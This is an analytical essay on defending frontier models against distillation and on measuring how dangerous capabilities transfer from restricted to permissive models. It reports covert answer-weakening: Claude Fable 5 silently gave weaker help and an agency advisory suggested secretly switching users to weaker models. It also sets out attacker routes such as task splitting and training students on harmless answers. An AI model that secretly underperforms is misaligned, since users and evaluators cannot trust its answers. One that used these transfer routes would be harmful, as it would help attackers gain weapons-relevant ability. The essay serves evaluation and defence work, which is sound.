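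Developers also try to stop distillers from getting access to their models. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. It estimates that distillers now collect far less data. This is the best published sign that such defences work, though it doesn't measure how much capability distillers' models still gain from the text they collect.

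Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that when Fable 5's classifiers detect an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The distiller therefore gets a weaker teacher, though according to the US government, Z.ai considered even Opus 4.8 worth distilling.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security lists options including less detailed reasoning, inconsistent style, correct information presented through different reasoning, and switching to a weaker model without telling the user. The agencies give no measurements of how well these methods work. They also say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

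Some of these options had little effect in Jiang's tests. Even the heaviest paraphrasing left the student's maths score at 69.4%, slightly above the score with no defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones hardly affected maths or coding, and lowered a conversation score only from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. An honest customer who came under suspicion would also get wrong answers about 30% of the time.

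*Antidistillation is Cheap* reports better results from changing the style of traces, which lowered its students' accuracy on GSM8K. The results may differ because Jiang's student was already a capable assistant. It may have had little to learn from the teacher, in which case any defence would have had little learning to prevent.

### Costs to users, researchers and evaluators

Hiding a model's reasoning disadvantages every customer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that reasoning traces help people understand how a model reached its answer and strengthen their trust in it. Someone checking a proof or looking for a bug may need the steps that a summary leaves out.

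Targeted measures spare most customers but depend on correctly identifying those who are distilling the model. Normal research also involves collecting a model's worked solutions or asking it to grade answers, and the Forum's brief calls distinguishing such research from distillation a significant technical challenge. Mistakes are easier to correct when users know they have been affected, as they do with Fable's distillation classifier, because the model displays a notice when it switches to Opus.

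Anthropic initially made Claude Fable 5 give weaker help, without telling users, on requests about building frontier language models. This affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard was separate from the one against distillation, but it is the clearest public example of silently weakening a model's answers. Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised, made the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives.

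A reasonable argument for silence is that attackers can learn from a visible block what the classifier caught. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the weakening and hesitated to use Fable at all. Users also can't report false positives they never see, so the developer loses complaints that would help it improve the classifier.

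Outside evaluators are particularly likely to be suspected of distillation. Anthropic says the signs of distillation are large volumes of repetitive prompts concentrated in a few areas, and a benchmark run looks much the same on a smaller scale. If the developer silently weakened the answers, the evaluators would record a falsely low score and might conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Poor elicitation causes the same error, but here the evaluators could get the wrong result even if they made no mistakes.

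The advisory recommends telling safety researchers and third-party evaluators when a model changes, according to Help Net Security. That protects evaluators the developer knows about, but a university group using an ordinary account would probably not be told.

Switching between models complicates testing even when testers are told about it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a benchmark on which Fable passed 22.0% of tasks overall and 17.6% of those that its safeguards sent to Opus. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. When testers are told about a switch, they can at least report the affected tasks separately.

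### Why blocked accounts are a poor measure

Banning thousands of accounts may do little to limit what a student model learns. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says that new accounts replace banned ones. The Center for a New American Security describes a reseller that lists bans among its ordinary operating costs. A rise in bans could reflect either better detection or more attempts.

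Measuring the text that distillers collect is better, but still indirect. In the chemistry study, 5,000 harmless answers were enough for a substantial gain. What matters is how much of the student's improvement a defence removes:

$$\text{gain removed} = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{defended}} - s_0}{s_{\text{undefended}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the student's score before training, and the other two are its scores after training on defended and undefended text. If a student starts at 60% and reaches 68% with undefended text but only 64% with defended text, the defence has removed half the gain. Jiang instead divides the defended score by the undefended one, which gives 0.94 and makes the same defence look nearly useless. A value above 100% means that training on defended text made the student worse, but this adds no protection because whoever trained it can go back to the original copy.

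Anthropic's definition of a successful attack requires both a real improvement in coding, cyberattack or biology tests and around 10,000 or more transcripts. A small group that collected only as many answers as the chemistry study used could fall below that volume limit and still gain a dangerous ability. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because transcripts of agents at work can be far longer than single answers.

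### Ordinary, correct answers

Most of these defences target reasoning traces, and they probably help much less when a student model can learn what it needs from the final answers. The students in the chemistry study learned from finished instructions for making harmless compounds, so hiding the reasoning behind those instructions would have left the training data almost unchanged. Hiding the reasoning also made no difference to Jiang's coding results. Anthropic's mixed results in biology may have a similar cause, although the public account includes no explanation.

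Antidistillation sampling could in principle also limit the transfer of dangerous abilities. Savani and colleagues note that the developer can choose a loss $\ell$ that measures almost any ability. A developer could measure the stand-in's loss on chemical weapons tasks, then have its own model word answers about harmless chemistry so that a model trained on them learns as little as possible about weapons. The tests described here all used maths or other ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether this would work.

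Antidistillation sampling would be harder to do safely for laboratory procedures than for maths. A strange sentence in the reasoning about a word problem is harmless if the answer is right, but in a laboratory procedure nearly every word is part of the answer. A small shift in the sampling probabilities could change a temperature or a quantity, and the person following the instructions would usually be an honest chemist.

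## How a dangerous-capability evaluation could measure transfer

Refusals, hidden reasoning and account bans limit the spread of a dangerous ability only if they reduce what other systems can do. Evaluators can measure this directly by giving a permissive model access to a restricted model's outputs and scoring it on dangerous tasks. Jones and colleagues tested models working together, and Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a model trained on another model's answers. A single evaluation could cover both routes and compare the new model with models attackers can already use.

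### The test, step by step

1. Describe the attacker's skill, budget and time, then choose a set of dangerous tasks and a way to grade them.
2. Take a strong open-weight model, remove its refusals and score it alone. Score it again when it splits each task and does every part itself, and again after training on its own answers to harmless questions. The best of these scores is the starting point.
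3. Let the permissive model consult the new restricted model while it works on the tasks.
4. Train a fresh copy of the permissive model on the restricted model's answers to questions it is willing to answer, then score that copy working alone.
5. Repeat both runs with the best helpers and teachers that attackers can already use, and spend the same money and effort on each.

The extra runs with the permissive model alone help evaluators avoid crediting the restricted model with gains that the permissive model can make without it. The restricted model's safeguards should stay on throughout, unlike in a test of maximal capability, because an attacker who splits tasks or collects training data gets only the answers that the safeguards let through.

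### Raw uplift and marginal contribution

Let $s_0$ be the permissive model's best score without help, and $s_r(m)$ its score with help from model $m$ by route $r$, which is either consultation during the task or training beforehand. $N$ is the new model, and $E$ is the set of existing models an attacker could use instead. The raw uplift $U$ and the marginal contribution $\Delta$ are

$$U = \max_r s_r(N) - s_0, \qquad \Delta = \max_r s_r(N) - \max\Big(s_0,\ \max_{r,\;e\in E} s_r(e)\Big)$$

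The marginal contribution is the new model's best result minus the best result an attacker could get without it. If this is negative, the attacker would ignore the new model, so the evaluators can count the contribution as zero.

In this invented example, the permissive model completes 30% of the tasks alone.

| Source of help | Score with help during the task | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
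| Existing model A | 52% | 44% |
| Existing model B | 48% | 55% |
| New model | 58% | 56% |

The raw uplift is 58 − 30 = 28 points, but the marginal contribution is only 3 points because an attacker could already reach 55% by training on model B's answers. Evaluators who tested only the help given during the task would have compared 58% with 52% and reported 6 points.

A small difference is also much harder to measure than a large one. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks, both the 28-point uplift and the 3-point marginal contribution have a standard error of about 7 points. The uplift is clearly real, but the marginal contribution could easily be zero or 10 points. Reducing its standard error to 1.5 points would take about 2,200 tasks, or somewhat fewer if the two setups tend to succeed on the same tasks.

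Choosing the best of several existing models biases the result in the new model's favour, because the chosen model's score may be partly due to luck. Evaluators can correct for this by scoring the chosen model again on fresh tasks.

### Marginal risk

The comparison with existing models comes from a debate about whether developers should publish model weights. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a 2023 policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add relative to closed models or older technologies. Withholding a model does not make anyone safer if the model only repeats what a web search would find.

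Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for analysing the risk that open models add. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had not completed this analysis.

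A marginal contribution measured in test points is only part of the evidence for one of those steps. A three-point gain may not matter if attackers still lack materials, but it may matter a great deal if it covers the one stage they could not manage before. The risk also depends on defences. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgement is a poor guide to the present, given the hacking results for recent open models such as GLM-5.3.

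The choice of baseline can change the answer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the baseline might exclude current AI systems, include only competitors' systems, or include the company's own. If model B in the example were the same developer's previous release, the developer would be making its new model look harmless by comparing it with a danger it had created itself.

Several companies already compare themselves with competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to this kind of marginal risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other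 developer, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Capability transfer is a good reason to distrust such comparisons. Williams and colleagues note that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers gain nothing from using the two models together, which they think is unlikely. The formula above has the same weakness, because it treats the new model as a replacement for the existing ones. Evaluators should therefore add a run in which the attacker can use the new model alongside the existing ones. If the permissive model in the example reached 66% with help from the new model and model B together, and the best combination of existing models reached 55%, the marginal contribution would be 11 points instead of 3.

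### Many small increases

The main objection to marginal risk is that a series of acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable total, as the gpt-oss case illustrated. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous ones a slippery slope. Transfer makes the increases easier to miss because the danger can grow in combinations of models that nobody has tested.

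The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects the concept of marginal risk, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The arithmetic can be misleading. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%. Stopping any one of them would lower it only to 96%, so each could call its own contribution small.

One reply is to set an absolute limit on risk first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators need a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely. It adds that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Such thresholds are mostly missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on how well they define their risk tolerance in terms that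 outsiders can verify, and all scored below 25%.

Another reply is to keep the baseline fixed. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers use the two inconsistently, and recommend that developers state which one they are using. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* leaves open whether baselines should be fixed. It acknowledges that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", but says fixed ones could hold back careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

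Evaluators can report every figure from the same runs. If an attacker with 2023 tools would have completed 10% of the tasks in the example, the report could give the absolute score of 58%, the 48-point rise since 2023, and the 3-point marginal contribution. Evaluators should use the absolute score to decide whether the combination has crossed a capability threshold. The marginal contribution is better suited to estimating how much withholding this model would help.

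### Choices that decide the result

A weak permissive partner model can make the new model's uplift look large, and a strong one can make it disappear, as happened on Brown and colleagues' biology questions. Evaluators should therefore try several partners and report the highest combined score, even if a weaker partner gained more. The baseline should use whichever partner does best without the new model.

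Given UK AISI's lag estimate, a partner much stronger than today's best could appear while the tested model is still on sale. A developer could use one of its own older models, with the refusals removed, as a stand-in for that future partner. This would give only a rough forecast, since models from the same company may work together unusually well.

The comparison should include only existing helper and teacher models that the assumed attacker can access. For example, a model available only to a few vetted companies doesn't belong in the baseline for a small criminal group. Evaluators should also include several teachers, because the strongest model isn't always the best one to learn from.

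This part may require cooperation between companies, because a developer's terms may prohibit training on its model's outputs. Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations. A government institute could also run the comparison under agreements with several developers, which would give each company less opportunity to choose a flattering baseline.

Attackers differ in how many answers they can collect, so evaluators could train students on datasets of two or three sizes and report how the score changes. They should also decide whether to collect the same number of answers from each teacher or spend the same amount on each. Attackers have budgets, and an older, cheaper teacher may supply many more answers for the same price.

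Judging by the chemistry study, an evaluator who picks a subject far from the dangerous one could find little transfer even from a very good teacher. A better choice is the subject closest to the dangerous one that the restricted model will still discuss.

Kaunismaa and colleagues' method for choosing questions could serve as a template. They searched PubChem, a public chemical database, for organic compounds associated with at least 400 patents, removed those that failed their harmlessness filter, and had the restricted model write a question about making each remaining compound. Evaluators should also build a second dataset without that filter and include everything that gets past the safeguards.

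Evaluators should use one set of dangerous tasks to choose the subject and another to measure the final result. If they tried ten subjects and reported the best score on the same tasks, they would exaggerate the transfer.

**Elicitation.** Jones and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. They suggest that a permissive model could do better as an agent that calls the stronger model repeatedly, or after being trained with reinforcement learning to exploit the stronger model. An evaluation should at least try the agent approach, which needs no training.

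Elicitation also has to be equally good for every model. Poor prompts for the new model understate its marginal contribution, while poor prompts for the existing models overstate it. A developer evaluating its own model has an incentive to understate the contribution, but it probably also knows that model best, so it could easily prompt the other models less well and overstate the contribution instead. This is another reason to write down the procedure in advance, as Zhang recommends for assumptions about the attacker, and to let outsiders run part of the test.

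### When to repeat the test

A tested model's marginal contribution can rise even if its developer changes nothing, because a stronger permissive model can use advice that a weaker one couldn't follow. Suppose someone releases a better permissive model after the test in the example. It scores 50% alone, 60% with the best existing help and 75% with the tested model's help. The tested model's marginal contribution has then risen from 3 points to 15.

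The marginal contribution can also fall to zero if a competitor releases an equally useful helper. The attacker would still complete 75% of the tasks, so a falling marginal contribution is no reason to stop testing.

Developers should repeat the test when:

- a new permissive model clearly beats the partner from the last test;
- a better teacher becomes available, which matters most for open-weight developers;
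- the tested model's developer loosens its safeguards, reveals more of its reasoning or cuts its prices substantially;
- researchers publish a much better method of splitting tasks or training students.

Testing on a regular schedule would catch gradual changes that would not otherwise prompt a retest. Once a year is probably too infrequent, given how quickly open models have been catching up. Every three or four months would be more reasonable for hacking, at least while the lag stays in the range UK AISI estimated.

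Most repeat evaluations could use only a sample of tasks at first. An evaluator can score a new permissive model on the sample, alone and with help, then run the full test only if the result changes noticeably. The developer of a restricted model can respond to the result by tightening the model's safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, but can warn defenders and use the result when deciding about the next release.

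### What current rules and company reports cover

In the company frameworks that Williams and colleagues quote, other developers' models serve mainly as a baseline for the company's own risk or safeguards. None of the quoted clauses requires a company to measure what someone else's model could gain from the company's own model. The frameworks were in force in October 2025, and companies have since revised some of them.

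The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer. Signatories must gather information beyond their own model, which can include market analyses of other models' capabilities. They must also run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, defined, for example, by time or user access. They must review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if the risks from one of their models have changed materially. A signatory could treat the release of a new partner model as such a change, but the Code's examples of such changes concern the signatory's own models and safeguards.

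The Code's rules on elicitation would also support a transfer test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them as requiring methods, such as fine-tuning and tools, that match the abilities of likely misusers. Likely misusers have other models, so a signatory could reasonably include some in its evaluation. But these provisions do not specify a transfer test.

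Companies have run parts of the test. In the training experiments described earlier, Anthropic compared defended text with undefended text, and OpenAI compared exact reasoning traces with summaries. Neither comparison shows how much more a student gains from the company's model than it would from teachers that are already available. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

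### Too many combinations

Evaluators could not thoroughly test every combination of models, route and budget. Ten permissive models, ten restricted models and two routes make 200 combinations for a single dangerous subject, even before they vary the budget.

Evaluators don't need to test every combination of models, because an attacker needs only one good combination. They can drop old or weak models and try the rest on a few tasks. In the insecure-code experiment, the choice of permissive partner mattered far more than the choice of Claude model as its helper. If that pattern holds elsewhere, evaluators should test many partners with a few helpers.

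Screening will still miss some dangerous pairs, because a model's score when tested alone poorly predicts how well it uses help, as the results for Mistral and Mixtral showed. The highest score in a limited test is therefore best read as a minimum. It is still more informative than testing the restricted model alone, which does not measure what the pair can do.

### Responsibility for other people's models

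A developer may object that it shouldn't be held responsible for harm done with a model it didn't build. This objection is partly fair, because the permissive model's developer may have published the weights with little testing, and the attacker may have broken several companies' rules.

Measuring a model's contribution doesn't settle who is to blame, and marginal contributions would be a bad way to divide the blame. In the insecure-code experiment, Llama 2 70B had a success rate of 3.3% without Claude 3 Opus, Opus had a rate of 0% without a permissive partner, and the two together reached 42.7%. If those were the only two models, removing Opus would lower the success rate by 39.4 percentage points, and removing Llama would lower it by 42.7. These contributions add up to 82.1 points, almost twice the pair's success rate.

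The opposite happens when models can replace each other, and each model's marginal contribution can be zero. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after asbestos exposure at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable anyway. Williams and colleagues don't attempt a full legal analysis, so the comparison shows only that a marginal contribution of zero may not excuse a company.

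The practical reason to test is that each developer needs to know what its own decisions would change. The restricted model's developer controls its filters, its prices and how much reasoning customers see, and an open-weight developer decides whether to publish. Waiting for everyone else to behave better is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

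### Building the harmful system

The training part of the test could produce a model that is better at designing weapons or attacking computers than any open model. Someone could steal that model, and a detailed report could show attackers which teacher and subject to use.

Evaluators can first test a model that queries a restricted model during a task, because this creates no new weights. If the combination crosses a threshold, they may not need to train anything. They can't always skip training, though, because a student keeps its ability even after the teacher's developer closes the account used to access the teacher.

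The danger a student model poses depends on what the evaluators have that attackers lack. A small group could train its own student on 5,000 ordinary answers from a model already on sale. A student trained on an unreleased model's answers, or on answers collected with the safeguards off, could far exceed what such a group could make. Evaluators should protect that student as carefully as the teacher's weights, limit the number of people with access, and delete it after the test. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it fine-tuned gpt-oss, and it did not release the modified model.

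Harmless stand-in tasks can reduce the danger further. They work fairly well for checking a grading method, and the chemistry study used published procedures for ordinary compounds in this way. They are less useful for testing task splitting, because a restricted model will usually complete a harmless task by itself. Evaluators might instead forbid the restricted model from doing certain steps and have the permissive model do only those. That would measure how well the models cooperate, but not which steps the restricted model's real safeguards would block.

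The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests releasing some test questions and keeping the rest private. When publishing the results of a transfer test, the developer could release the overall scores, the baseline and the size of the training set, but share the exact questions and the most effective pairing of models only with government evaluators and the other developers concerned.
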